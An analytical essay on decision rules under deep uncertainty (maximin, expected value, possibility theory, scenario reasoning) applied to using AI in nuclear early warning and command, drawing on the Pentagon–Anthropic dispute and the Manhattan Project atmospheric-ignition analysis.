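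The political scientist John Mueller thinks alarm about nuclear weapons has done harm. In *Atomic Obsession* (2009), he argued that the weapons have had at best a limited effect on history and have wasted much money and effort. In *The Dangers of Alarmism*, he made the broader claim that every foreign policy threat widely accepted as significant in recent decades had been unwisely exaggerated. A reviewer for Times Higher Education was unconvinced by much of *Atomic Obsession* but recommended it as an important counter-argument.

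Past exaggeration is a reason to discount the next alarm, but it does not establish how large the discount should be. A threat can be exaggerated and still be large enough to justify action. Mueller's view of history could also support caution about AI. If nuclear weapons did little to prevent a third world war, as he believes, a state would lose little by responding to warnings more slowly, and Rawls's second condition would be easier to meet.

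The critics' most practical objection is that preparing for the worst case can use up money and attention needed for other dangers. Sunstein imagined a society facing many potentially catastrophic hazards of unknown probability, and an equal number that are extremely bad but not catastrophic, some with a 90 per cent chance of occurring. If it followed maximin, it might spend everything on the first few catastrophic hazards and have nothing left for the others. A defence ministry has the same problem on a smaller scale, because the money it spends guarding against one imagined failure of an AI system cannot also pay for better radars or crisis hotlines.

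In *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein called maximin a terrible idea for regulation in general but listed four situations in which it is attractive. In two, the worst case is either fairly likely or so bad that even a small chance of it counts heavily, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis may already recommend eliminating it. The other two are uncertainty in Knight's sense and "fat tails", in which extreme outcomes are more common than the usual distributions imply.

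In his 2024 article, Sunstein answered a standard objection to maximin. Many economists have argued that only an infinitely risk-averse person would follow the rule, giving up any gain to avoid the tiniest chance of disaster. Sunstein replied that this assumes the chance is known to be tiny, whereas the rule is meant for cases in which nobody knows the chance. He proposed asking how much worse the worst outcome is than the alternatives, and what would be lost by avoiding it. Suppose one option leads to an outcome between −5 and 10 and another to an outcome between −6 and 15. Under maximin, one would choose the first, but this is sensible only if the difference between −5 and −6 matters a great deal. Sunstein thought it reasonable to take strong protective measures against a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability when waiting for more information would be imprudent.

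Sunstein and Gardiner therefore disagree less about the rule than about how often its conditions hold. Sunstein thought that complete uncertainty was rare and that analysts can usually give a range for the probability, such as 1 to 5 per cent, even if they know nothing about where in that range it falls. He called this bounded uncertainty.

### One choice under several rules

Suppose, using invented figures, that a state's old warning system has a yearly chance of causing a nuclear catastrophe of between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. Adding an AI classifier would change the range to between one in 100,000 and one in 100. The new range extends lower because the classifier may catch errors that officers miss, and higher because it may have a hidden flaw that misleads everyone at once.

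Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, cannot settle the choice here because the worst outcome of both options is nuclear war. The rule is applied without regard to which option makes nuclear war more likely.

Maximin over probabilities instead compares the worst figure in each range, which is one in 1,000 for the old system and one in 100 with the classifier, so the state keeps the old system. Decision theorists call a general version of this rule Γ-maximin, and Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, treated it as one expression of precaution.

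An analyst finds the expected value of an option by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding the results. Here the loss is the same in both cases, so if the options are otherwise equally good, the analyst only has to compare the average probabilities. But each average, and therefore the answer, depends on how the analyst weights the different parts of the range.

| Weights within each range | Old system, per year | With the classifier, per year | Better option |
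|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for every value | 0.055% | 0.50% | Old system |
| Equal weight for every tenfold step | 0.039% | 0.14% | Old system |
| Old system equally likely to be at either end; classifier 97% likely to be at its low end and 3% at its high end | 0.055% | 0.031% | Classifier |

In the first two rows, the analyst's ignorance is the reason for equal weights, but the resulting averages for the classifier differ more than threefold. Sunstein made a similar criticism of the principle of insufficient reason, under which people without information should treat all possibilities as equally likely. He called it essentially arbitrary, since a lack of information is not evidence that the possibilities are equally likely.

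The analyst can instead calculate how likely the hidden flaw would have to be to change the decision. Let *q* be the chance that the classifier is at the high end of its range, and suppose that it is otherwise at the low end. Its average risk is

0.01 × *q* + 0.00001 × (1 − *q*).

This equals the old system's average of 0.00055 when *q* is about 5.4 per cent, and the classifier is better only if *q* is lower. That threshold would be about 0.9 per cent if the old system were as good as its range allows, and about 9.9 per cent if it were as bad as its range allows. A person who puts the chance of a serious hidden flaw at 20 per cent should therefore keep the old system, and one who puts it at one in 1,000 should install the classifier, wherever the old system falls within its range. Sunstein recommended break-even calculations of this kind for bounded uncertainty. They narrow the argument to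 whether *q* is above or below the threshold, though they do not supply *q* itself.

Maximin over probabilities would keep the old system even if *q* were one in a million. Critics would find this absurd, since the classifier's average risk would then be about 55 times lower. A defender could answer that someone who really knew that *q* was one in a million would not need maximin. This defence works only while the decision-maker really doesn't know *q*, and it weakens as tests accumulate.

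The rule's recommendation also depends on who sets the upper limit of each range. The highest values in Barrett and colleagues' main estimate for the American and Russian systems were around 7 per cent per year. If the state used that as the upper limit for its old system and left the classifier's at 1 per cent, the rule would recommend the classifier. But the classifier would work with the same officers and leaders, whose behaviour accounts for much of the uncertainty, so the analyst should probably raise the classifier's upper limit too.

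The state could also wait. Suppose *q* is 3 per cent, as in the last row of the table, and that running the classifier for a year without showing its output to decision-makers would reveal any serious flaw. During that year the state would bear a risk of 0.055 per cent instead of 0.031 per cent. It would then install the classifier only if it was sound, and its average risk would fall to about 0.003 per cent per year. Within the following year, this reduction would outweigh the extra risk taken during the trial. However, a peacetime trial could miss a flaw that appears only in a crisis.

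### Leaving out very small probabilities

One way to stop remote catastrophes from dominating decisions is to treat every probability below some threshold as zero. People often do this. Sunstein cited a study in which 90 per cent of participants said they would not wear a seat belt after hearing that the chance of dying in an accident was one in four million per trip. That may be sensible for one trip, but over 40,000 trips, an illustrative figure for a lifetime of travel, the chance adds up to about 1 per cent.

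A small risk also adds up across people. Sunstein wrote that an individual may do best to ignore a risk of one in 500,000, but that it deserves a regulator's attention if 200 million people face it. On average, that risk would harm 400 of them.

For nuclear command, the first difficulty is deciding what counts as one outcome. Suppose a state ignores anything less likely than one in 10,000 per year, and its AI warning system could cause a mistaken launch in ten different ways, each with a yearly probability of one in 20,000 (invented figures again). An analyst who treats "a mistaken launch" as one outcome gets a yearly probability of about one in 2,000, well above the threshold, while one who lists the ten ways separately may ignore them all. Both descriptions are accurate, but they lead to opposite decisions. Measuring the risk over shorter periods has the same effect, because one in 2,000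 per year is only about one in 730,000 per day.

A government could fix the grouping in advance, for example by always considering all mistaken launches over fifty years together. This resembles a limit on the combined probability of an accident and removes the easiest way to manipulate the result. But someone still has to choose the group and the period. A developer might also seek approval for each software update separately. If each of 100 updates in a year added a risk of one in 100,000, each would fall below the threshold, but together they would add about one in 1,000.

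Expected value has no threshold, so it avoids these problems, but tiny probabilities can dominate it if the imagined stakes are large enough. Suppose a nuclear war would kill 100 million people and a new safeguard reduces its yearly probability from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. On average, the safeguard saves 90,000 lives a year. Someone then suggests a one in a trillion chance per year that the safeguard will somehow lead to human extinction, which would prevent a billion billion future lives. The expected loss is a million lives a year, more than ten times the benefit. An analyst who accepts these numbers would reject a safeguard against a known danger because of a possibility for which there is no evidence. If anyone still objects, the person who suggested it can answer by imagining an even larger future.

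Philosophers call the willingness to accept such conclusions fanaticism. It is hard to avoid without also rejecting trades that look very good. If one plan is certain to save a million people and another has a 99 per cent chance of saving ten times as many, most people would choose the second. After 2,000 such trades, each multiplying the number of people by ten and the probability of success by 0.99, the final plan has about a one in 540 million chance of saving an absurdly large number of people. Someone who prefers the original plan must either refuse at least one trade or accept every trade and still deny that the last plan is better than the first.

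Most decisions about AI in nuclear command do not depend on solving this puzzle. The yearly probabilities that analysts debate range from several per cent down to one in 10 million. If a war would kill 100 million people, even a 1 in 1,000 chance per year means an average of 100,000 deaths a year, which is enough to justify expensive safeguards. Fanaticism becomes a serious problem when an analyst includes all future generations and relies on probabilities that no evidence supports. The analyst can then just as easily imagine a one in a trillion chance that the AI system saves humanity, and has no way to tell from expected value which possibility should count for more.

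### The worst case of not using AI

In early 2026, the Pentagon and the American AI company Anthropic had a dispute in which each side had a worst case in mind. Anthropic did not allow the military to use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. According to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026), the Pentagon wanted permission to use the models for any lawful purpose. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, said the most advanced AI systems were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. His worst case was that such weapons would kill soldiers or civilians by mistake.

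The Pentagon's worst case was an incoming missile. In *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, Albergotti (2026) reported for Semafor that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, questioned Amodei about this in early December. Michael asked whether Anthropic would refuse to help because of its ban if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and its models could stop them. People familiar with the administration said that Amodei told the Pentagon to check with Anthropic during the attack. *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026), a Washington Post story in The Philadelphia Inquirer, placed the discussion in January and described an intercontinental missile. In that story, a defence official gave a similar version of Amodei's answer, that the Pentagon could call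 and the two sides would work it out.

An Anthropic spokesman told Albergotti that the accusation was "patently false" and that every version of the company's proposed contract would have allowed missile defence. The accounts of what Amodei said conflict, and no public record of the conversation settles which is right. If the company described its proposals accurately, the two sides did not disagree about missile defence, the case that supposedly divided them.

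SecurityWeek reported that Michael later described a more urgent version of the scenario, with only 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile, and argued that the military needed AI for Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield.

Maximin seems to favour AI for the narrow decision of whether to fire an interceptor. A missile that isn't stopped may destroy a city, while an AI that fires at the wrong object may bring down an airliner, which is terrible but far less bad. Anthropic's stated exception for missile defence fits this ranking. But the comparison assumes that a mistaken interception has no larger consequences, and it ignores how likely an attack is and how much AI would improve the defence.

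Suppose, with invented figures, that the yearly chance of a missile attack that would kill all one million people in a city is one in 1,000, and that AI raises the chance of interception from 40 to 60 per cent. The AI then saves an average of 200 lives a year. If it also has a one in 100 chance per year of shooting down an airliner with 300 people aboard, it kills an average of three people a year. The AI is clearly worth having. Now suppose that one mistaken interception in 1,000 leads a rival to believe that a war has begun, and that the resulting nuclear exchange kills 100 million people. That adds an average of 1,000 deaths a year, so the AI does more harm than good.

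The argument for automatic interception also does not apply to retaliation. During the dispute, a senior defence official reaffirmed to the Washington Post that people would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. But an AI system that detects missiles for the interceptors could also supply the warning the president relies on. The interceptors may have only 90 seconds, so it can make sense to let the system act on an uncertain detection. If officers passed the same detection to the president as a confirmed attack, the mistake could do far more harm than shooting down an airliner.

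## What an imagined scenario shows about its probability

The Pentagon and Anthropic quarrelled over a hypothetical missile attack. Much of the debate about AI and nuclear weapons also relies on imagined scenarios, because there are so few real cases to discuss. Someone describes how a catastrophe could happen, and everyone else has to decide how much the description proves.

### From conceivable to possible

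People can seem to conceive of things that could not exist. *The Epistemology of Modality* (Mallozzi, Vaidya and Wallner, 2021), a survey of how people know what is possible, gives the examples of transparent iron and water without hydrogen. Someone who has never learned what water consists of can easily picture such water. This is a difficulty for the 18th-century philosopher David Hume's view that whatever the mind clearly conceives is possible.

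Stephen Yablo replied in 1993 that conceiving of something is evidence that it is possible, though further facts can overturn that evidence. By conceiving of something, he meant imagining a world in which one takes it to be true. This makes it seem possible, much as seeing an object makes it seem to be there. People reasonably trust their eyes despite illusions, and Yablo thought they could trust imagination in the same provisional way. He admitted that we understand how sight goes wrong much better than how imagination does.

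David Chalmers argued for a stronger claim with stricter conditions, that conceivability guarantees possibility if it is ideal, positive and primary. It is ideal if no further reasoning would expose a mistake. It is positive if the person has imagined a coherent situation in enough detail to make the claim true, and hasn't merely failed to find a contradiction. It is primary if the claim is consistent with everything people can know without observation. Mallozzi and colleagues ask whether any human being reasons well enough to meet the ideal standard.

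For weapons, the condition about observation matters most. Nobody can learn how a launch circuit is wired without examining it or trusting someone who has. Primary conceivability does not depend on such facts, so a machine-ordered launch would count as conceivable even if every missile in the world needed two people to turn keys. Chalmers was concerned with metaphysical possibility, which the laws of nature do not restrict. Only some metaphysical possibilities are physically possible, and fewer still are practically possible, because that depends on particular equipment and circumstances. A government considering a warning system needs to know what is practically possible.

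Peter van Inwagen doubted that imagination can tell us much about remote possibilities. According to *Precis of Van Inwagen's "Modal Epistemology"* (2021), he accepted that people know many possibilities close to everyday life and science, but denied that they can have even a reasonable belief about remote ones, such as souls existing without bodies. He compared this to eyesight, which becomes less reliable as objects get farther away. Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri, in *Moderate Modal Skepticism*, object that his argument assumes Yablo's account, which they think has two problems. If they are right, van Inwagen needs another argument, but their objection alone gives no reason to trust imagination about remote cases.

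Engineers working on AI in nuclear command know switches, keys and software well enough to judge whether one could operate another. But how leaders would treat a learned model's output during a nuclear attack is far outside anyone's experience, so imagination is a poor guide to it.

### A story with a missing step

Suppose a novelist writes that an AI system in a warning centre reports incoming missiles and orders a launch, and the country's own missiles leave their silos. The story is consistent, but the novelist has not explained how the software would get past the crews' sealed codes and the two-person rule in the American launch chain.

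Filling the gap in the story turns it into a different story. If the software forges an order and the crews believe it, people still fire the missiles, but because they were deceived. If a contractor once connected the launch circuit to a network and forgot about it, the story depends on a cable that an inspector can look for. If the government removed the crews on purpose, the danger comes from a political decision. The original story is not evidence for any of these versions.

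Mallozzi and colleagues ask how much detail someone must imagine before a scenario counts as evidence of possibility. For a weapons system, a reasonable standard is that existing equipment and procedures could produce every step. Outsiders can rarely meet this standard because much of the detail is secret. Often they can say only that they know of nothing that would prevent the scenario. That is weak evidence when they know little about the safeguards, but it is stronger when someone with full access has looked for an obstacle and found none.

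### Which scenarios to count

It is also a mistake to treat a scenario as impossible until someone has proved that it could happen. The philosopher Gregor Betz has studied this problem mainly in climate science, where researchers often have to describe possible futures without reliable probabilities. In *Varieties of Possibility* (2009), he described a methodological dilemma between two rules, modal inductivism and modal falsificationism. In *What's the worst case?* (2010), he argued that the dilemma arises when forecasters frame predictions about possible futures in traditional terms.

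Under modal inductivism, forecasters include a scenario only if they have shown that it is consistent with current knowledge. Under modal falsificationism, they include every scenario that nobody has shown to be inconsistent with that knowledge. The first approach may understate the worst case, because it leaves out real dangers that nobody understands yet. The second may greatly overstate it, because vague scenarios are hard to refute.

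*Fallacies in Scenario Reasoning* (Betz 2016) gives an example of the first error. In 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, based its range of possible sea-level rise entirely on model simulations. The models left out the melting of polar ice sheets, so they could not produce higher values, which nobody had shown to be impossible. *Underdetermination, Model-ensembles and Surprises* traces the IPCC's approach to modal inductivism, which it describes as severely flawed. *What range of future scenarios should climate policy be based on?* (2009) describes modal falsificationism as sounder but limited.

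Betz's solution was to distinguish several types of possibility. In *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making* (Betz 2016), analysts verify a possibility by showing that it is consistent with what they know, and falsify it by showing that it is not. Many scenarios are neither verified nor falsified. If CNN's sources are right, an AI-written falsehood setting off a military operation is a verified possibility. Software turning a mechanical key that it has no means of moving is a falsified one. An undiscovered flaw that makes a model misread satellite and radar data in the same way may be neither, depending on what tests of that model have shown. An inspection or a new test can move a scenario from one group to another.

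Betz acknowledged that these distinctions complicate the choice of a decision rule. Maximin, for example, compares options by their worst cases, and the worst verified possibility may be much milder than the worst one that nobody has refuted. Citing the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, Betz wrote that where people draw the line between possible and impossible can influence a decision as much as which rule they choose.

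Simulating a scenario on a computer does not by itself verify it. Betz pointed out that a simulated outcome is consistent with current knowledge only if the model's assumptions and starting conditions, taken together, are also consistent with that knowledge, and many models contain assumptions that their builders know to be false. Katzav reports in *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science* that climate models from about 2010 could simulate the collapse of a major Atlantic current system this century, but only if about ten times as much fresh water entered the ocean as had probably caused past collapses. Nobody could say precisely how this limitation affected the predictions, and Katzav warns that ignoring the danger of collapse would be irresponsible.

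The philosopher Corey Dethier objected that a model with false assumptions may still be reliable. Katzav accepts this, but argues that researchers often have no independent way to find out whether a given model is. Designers of nuclear war games are in a worse position than climate modellers, who can at least compare their models with past weather, because there has never been a nuclear exchange to compare a game with.

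A few extreme scenarios also cannot represent everything in between. Betz criticised the German electricity regulator for planning the grid around four scenarios that were supposed to cover the whole range. A policy that works in all four may fail under some other combination of conditions. Similarly, a warning system could correctly recognise a massive attack and an empty sky but fail on a single missile of unknown origin during a cyberattack.

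### Looking for the opposite possibility

Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, examined what he called mere possibility arguments, using nanotechnology as his example. In the negative version, someone argues against an action because it could lead to a bad result. Such arguments are sometimes sound. If a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly made pistol and is about to fire it at his own head for fun, it is enough to warn him that it might be loaded, because he gives up almost nothing by putting it down.

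But people can invent an unlimited number of these arguments. Hansson observed that almost any action could cause a social conflict that eventually leads to war. The same is true of doing nothing, so this possibility usually doesn't help people decide. People may also notice only the possibilities that others have already mentioned, or choose the ones that support their own side. In Betz's example of such a choice, an auditor estimated in 2015 that dismantling Germany's nuclear power stations would cost between 29.9 and 77.4 billion euros. The energy companies had set aside 38.3 billion, and the responsible minister concluded that this was enough.

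Hansson proposed two tests. The test of alternative effects is to look for an opposite result that is no less plausible and at least as important. AI in early warning could produce a false alarm that starts a war, but it could also expose a false alarm that would otherwise have started one. If nobody can tell which is more plausible, the mere possibility of the first is not a reason to reject the AI. Hansson noted that when the two results are equally important, the second only cancels the first, so it is not a reason to install the AI either.

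The test of alternative causes is whether the harm could arise just as easily without the proposed action. Warning systems produced false alarms long before anyone added learned models, so the objection that "AI could cause a false alarm" is too general to pass. A more specific objection, that one flaw in a shared model could corrupt both the satellite and radar readings, does better. Two sensors with separate software are much less likely to fail that way, so this objection applies specifically to designs with a shared model.

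The test of alternative effects is easy to abuse. A developer who wants to dismiss a warning can invent an opposite benefit and claim that nobody can compare the two. Betz described such arguments as weak and preliminary, because better evidence makes them obsolete. They are useful at the start of an investigation because they show which comparison needs to be settled with evidence.

*Coping with the Unpredictable Effects of Future Technologies* (2011), a later paper by Hansson, makes the tests part of a five-step procedure that also includes a scientific evaluation of the arguments. Arguments that survive deserve more weight if, among other things, the threatened effect is new or has no natural limit in space and time. A nuclear war caused by a learned model would be new, and its effects could spread across the world. But how serious such a war would be doesn't show how likely it is. Hopster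 reported a related problem for advocates of the precautionary principle: critics doubt that anyone can say how much evidence makes a threat realistic enough for the principle to apply.

### Possibility as an upper limit

Possibility theory, a branch of mathematics developed since the 1970s, gives the difference between possible and probable a precise form. Each event *A* has a possibility Π(*A*) between 0 and 1. Zero means that the event is impossible, and 1 means that nothing known counts against it. If *P*(*A*) is the event's probability, then

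*P*(*A*) ≤ Π(*A*).

The possibility is therefore an upper bound on the probability. If a mistaken launch next year has a possibility of 1, its probability could be one in a trillion or 99 per cent. Le Carrer's *On the guarantees derived from a possibilistic interpretation of ensemble predictions* also gives the lower bound, called necessity, which is 1 minus the possibility that the event does not happen. When both a launch and no launch are fully possible, the bounds on the probability of a launch are 0 and 1, so calling the launch "entirely possible" adds no information about how likely it is.

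The formula also covers both senses of "ruled out". A possibility of zero excludes an event in the strict sense, while a possibility of one in 10 million keeps its probability at or below Saltini and Pan's proposed limit. But justifying such a low possibility means overcoming the same testing problems as justifying such a low probability.

Analysts also have to be careful when they combine scenarios, because the possibility that at least one of several scenarios will occur is the highest of their separate possibilities, not the sum. In the earlier invented example of ten ways to launch by mistake, yearly probabilities of one in 20,000 each add up to one in 2,000 if no two ways can occur together. An analyst who gave each way a possibility of one in 20,000 would get the same figure for all ten combined, which is ten times too low to be an upper bound on the probability. For the bound to hold,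 at least one of the ways needs a possibility of one in 2,000 or more.

*Possible, Yes; Ignorant, Perhaps* (Lawson, 2026) explains why some forecasters want possibility theory. A statistician who has tossed a coin a hundred times and a pundit discussing two obscure teams may both give odds of 50:50, but only the statistician has evidence. Unlike a single probability, possibility theory can represent this difference. Katzav favours reasoning about possibilities but refuses to define them as upper limits on probability, partly to avoid bringing back the problems of estimating probabilities. He prefers to call something possible if it is consistent with approximately correct knowledge of how the world basically works. On that definition too, a possible event may be extremely unlikely.

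### Added details and missing branches

Adding an event to a story can never make it more probable, but a detailed story can seem more probable than a vague one. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this with professional forecasters in a 1983 paper. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break off. The second group gave higher estimates, even though any break that followed an invasion would also count as a break in the first group's question.

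The rule they violated is

*P*(*A* and *B*) = *P*(*A*) × *P*(*B* given *A*),

which can never be greater than *P*(*A*) or *P*(*B*). Suppose a story about a mistaken launch needs a conventional war, a forged video, a misled warning model and a president who believes it. If each step has a one in ten chance once the earlier ones have happened (invented figures), the whole story has a chance of one in 10,000. Yet each step may make the next one easier to picture, so the reader may find the ending more convincing than a bare statement that a mistaken launch could occur.

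The experiment does not show which group was closer to the truth. The invasion may have reminded the second group of a cause that the first had overlooked, in which case the first group's estimates were too low. A detailed scenario can therefore be useful to analysts if they treat it as one path among many and estimate its probability by multiplying the probabilities of its steps, rather than by how vivid it seems.

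In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree of the reasons why a car might not start and asked how often each was the cause. Some people received a tree with whole branches missing. They should have added the share of the missing causes to the category for all other problems, but they increased that category far too little, so their estimates largely left out the missing causes.

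As an invented example from nuclear warning, suppose a full list attributes 30 per cent of false alarms to sensors, 30 per cent to software, 30 per cent to people and 10 per cent to everything else. If someone deletes software from the list, "everything else" should rise to 40 per cent. A reader who leaves it near 10 per cent has overlooked most of the false alarms caused by software. Vivid scenarios and incomplete lists can distort the same assessment in opposite directions, and the two errors may not cancel out.

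Asking experts does not remove the difficulty. Betz warned against treating an expert's figure as a probability when nobody has shown that the expert has relevant experience. In one climate study he cited, the experts' estimates violated the rules of probability. In *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events*, Wright reports fundamental weaknesses in all existing methods, including expert judgement, statistical forecasting and prediction markets. The surveys of nuclear risk also call for caution, because nuclear wars are too rare for superforecasters' good records to show that they can predict them.

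### Keeping room for "something else"

People can know that their list of causes is incomplete without knowing what is missing. Not having thought of a possibility at all is called unawareness, and it differs from considering a possibility and judging it unlikely. Betz noted that refuting every hypothesis anyone has put forward does not show that an event is impossible, because someone may still think of another. A complete estimate therefore has to include a term for causes that nobody has listed:

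*P*(launch) = *P*(launch from a listed cause) + *P*(launch from something else).

Leaving out the last term amounts to claiming that the list is complete, but the term's value is hard to estimate. Suppose the listed causes of a mistaken launch add up to one in 20 million per year (all figures here are invented). One analyst adds another one in 20 million for unlisted causes and gets one in 10 million, which just meets Saltini and Pan's limit. Another adds one in 10,000 and exceeds the limit about a thousandfold. Both may have read the same reports and agree about every listed cause.

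New evidence does not easily settle their disagreement. Normally, an observation supports a hypothesis if the hypothesis makes that observation more likely than its rivals do. The hypothesis of "something else", which statisticians call the catch-all hypothesis, is too vague to compare in this way. Nobody can calculate how likely ten years without incident would be if an unknown cause were at work, because that depends on the cause. An unknown cause might produce a small fault every month, or it might have no effect until the first day of a war.

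Lawson records the ignorance openly. In his weather forecasts, even the best-supported outcome may have a possibility below 1. If it has 0.75, the remaining 0.25 indicates how poorly the forecaster's knowledge covers the situation. But the true probability may then fall outside the usual bounds, and forecasters still have to decide how far below 1 the highest possibility should be.

Past experience is a rough guide to how much probability to allow for causes nobody has listed. If investigators keep finding unlisted causes of false alarms, that allowance should probably be large. A search by outsiders can also turn unknown causes into known ones. Each discovery lowers the allowance by removing one unknown cause, but also raises it by suggesting that the original list was less complete than people thought.

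### Rehearsing escalation

AI can now generate large numbers of imagined scenarios. In *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, Nazir and Imtiaz claim that generative AI in wargaming makes unlikely forms of escalation seem normal by modelling them repeatedly. They imagine an AI that identifies a pre-emptive strike as the best option in six out of ten simulations. They think that number would influence how the planners who ran the simulations assess real threats.

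Planners who did this would be committing what Betz calls the frequency fallacy. His example is a study of 162 energy scenarios, which concluded that some renewable sources were more likely than others to play an important role. In the wargame, the figure of six out of ten applies to a particular model with particular instructions and starting situations. Running it a thousand times would give a more precise figure for that model, but no new information about a real adversary. Adding other models might not help much either, since any agreement between them may come from similar training data. The figure also measures how often a strike scored best in the game, not how often a government would order one.

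Nazir and Imtiaz claim that planners make this mistake, but they offer no study of planners to support the claim. They describe simulations in which AI models played national leaders and escalated under pressure, but these show how the models behaved, not how the simulations affected the people who ran them. Tversky and Kahneman's experiment gives the claim some indirect support, because forecasters judged a crisis more likely when they were given a plausible path to it, though they did not see the same crisis repeatedly. Hansson's test also suggests an opposite effect, since planners who repeatedly see a small clash end in disaster might become more careful.

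An armed force could test this by randomly assigning officers to run the same simulated crisis either once or 20 times, and asking them before and after how likely a real adversary would be to strike first. Both groups would receive the same information about the adversary. If the estimates rose more among the officers who ran the crisis 20 times, that would be direct evidence for Nazir and Imtiaz's claim.

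## How far to trust an argument that a catastrophe is impossible

A proof that a catastrophe cannot happen would make it unnecessary to estimate its probability, but the proof may contain a mistake. Physicists have faced this problem several times because some of their experiments seemed to carry a small chance of destroying the world.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller warned colleagues that the heat of an atomic bomb might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion releases energy, so the reaction might heat the surrounding air, cause more fusion there and spread through the whole atmosphere. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that Hans Bethe, who headed the theory division at the Los Alamos laboratory, thought this very unlikely. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* quotes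 Bethe as saying he "didn't believe it from the first minute". J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, was worried enough to consult the physicist Arthur Compton, and they concluded that more experiments were needed. When the first bomb exploded in July 1945, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument against ignition in a classified report in 1946, a year after that explosion. The reaction can spread only if newly heated air gains more energy from fusion than it loses. Most of the loss comes from electrons emitting X-rays, which escape because the air is transparent to them. Lacking measurements, they chose values that would exaggerate the danger. They assumed that nitrogen nuclei fuse about as readily as their size allows, and that each fusion releases as much energy as the most energetic likely reaction.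 Even so, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature.

They called the ratio of losses to gains the safety factor. It shrank as the temperature rose. Wiescher quotes their lowest value, about 1.6, in *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*. That was at roughly 100 billion degrees, which only bombs far larger than those then planned could produce. Wiescher and Langanke say the air actually heated to a few million degrees, where nitrogen nuclei very rarely fuse.

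Konopinski and his colleagues did not claim complete certainty in their report. They called for further work because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, considered the report a fairly definitive refutation, but noted that it left open a remote possibility that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way.

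The report gave no probability of catastrophe either. But according to a 1959 article, Compton told an interviewer that he would have stopped the bomb tests if the chance had been greater than three in a million, and that calculation had put it slightly lower. Kent could not see how any meaningful calculation could have produced that number. When he asked Bethe about it in 2000, Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up and that it was far too large.

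Later research strengthened the case against ignition. In the 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory measured the fusion of nitrogen nuclei and found it less likely than the report had assumed. In 1979, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood calculated that igniting the oceans would require both a bomb with a yield of 20 million megatons and water with about twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as the oceans contain.

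### A prediction that was wrong by half

Los Alamos did, however, underestimate the yield of Castle Bravo, a thermonuclear device it tested in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, scientists had predicted 6 to 7 megatons, but the device produced 15. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

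The usual explanation for Castle Bravo is that its designers overlooked a reaction. The fuel contained two forms of lithium, and the designers supposedly failed to realise how much the heavier one, lithium-7, would add to the explosion. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) repeats this account in presenting Castle Bravo as an example of a flawed model in a serious experiment with known high stakes. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* also blames the unexpectedly large contribution of the lithium fuel.

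Two Los Alamos physicists, Bates and Chadwick, have since rejected that explanation in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (2024). They agreed that scientists knew little about lithium-7 before the test. Between March and July 1954, the estimate of how readily it produces tritium, a fusion fuel, rose more than sixfold. But modern simulations show that lithium-7 did not contribute very significantly to the yield, and colleagues at the Livermore laboratory got similar results with their own software. Bates and Chadwick suspected other faults in the original calculations, perhaps in how those calculations described materials under extreme conditions. They thought the real reason might never be fully understood.

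Castle Bravo is therefore still a good example of expert error, even though the usual account of the error is probably wrong. It also helps in judging the 1946 report, since a twofold error in the fusion rate would have eliminated the report's safety factor of 1.6. The report's conclusion was safer than this suggests, because its assumptions exaggerated the danger and real bombs never heated the air to anywhere near 100 billion degrees. The designers of Castle Bravo had no such margin because they were trying to predict the most likely yield.

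### A formula for flawed arguments

Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord and colleagues pointed out that this is the probability only if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound, and let P(X|A) be the probability of X if A is true. The overall probability is then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

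In their example, the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and a flaw would leave a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe:

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001.

The result is about one in a million, a thousand times the stated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. If the argument concludes that the catastrophe is impossible, P(X|A) is zero, but the second half of the formula remains.

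The formula matters most when the claimed probability is tiny. If the claimed risk were 10 per cent, the same doubt about the argument would hardly change the total.

Ord and colleagues cited a study of retractions in biomedical journals to show that one in 1,000 is not too high an estimate of the chance of a flaw. The study estimated that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 articles if every journal's articles received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. Many flawed articles are never retracted, so the true rate of serious flaws could be higher, though the rate may be lower in physics than in medicine.

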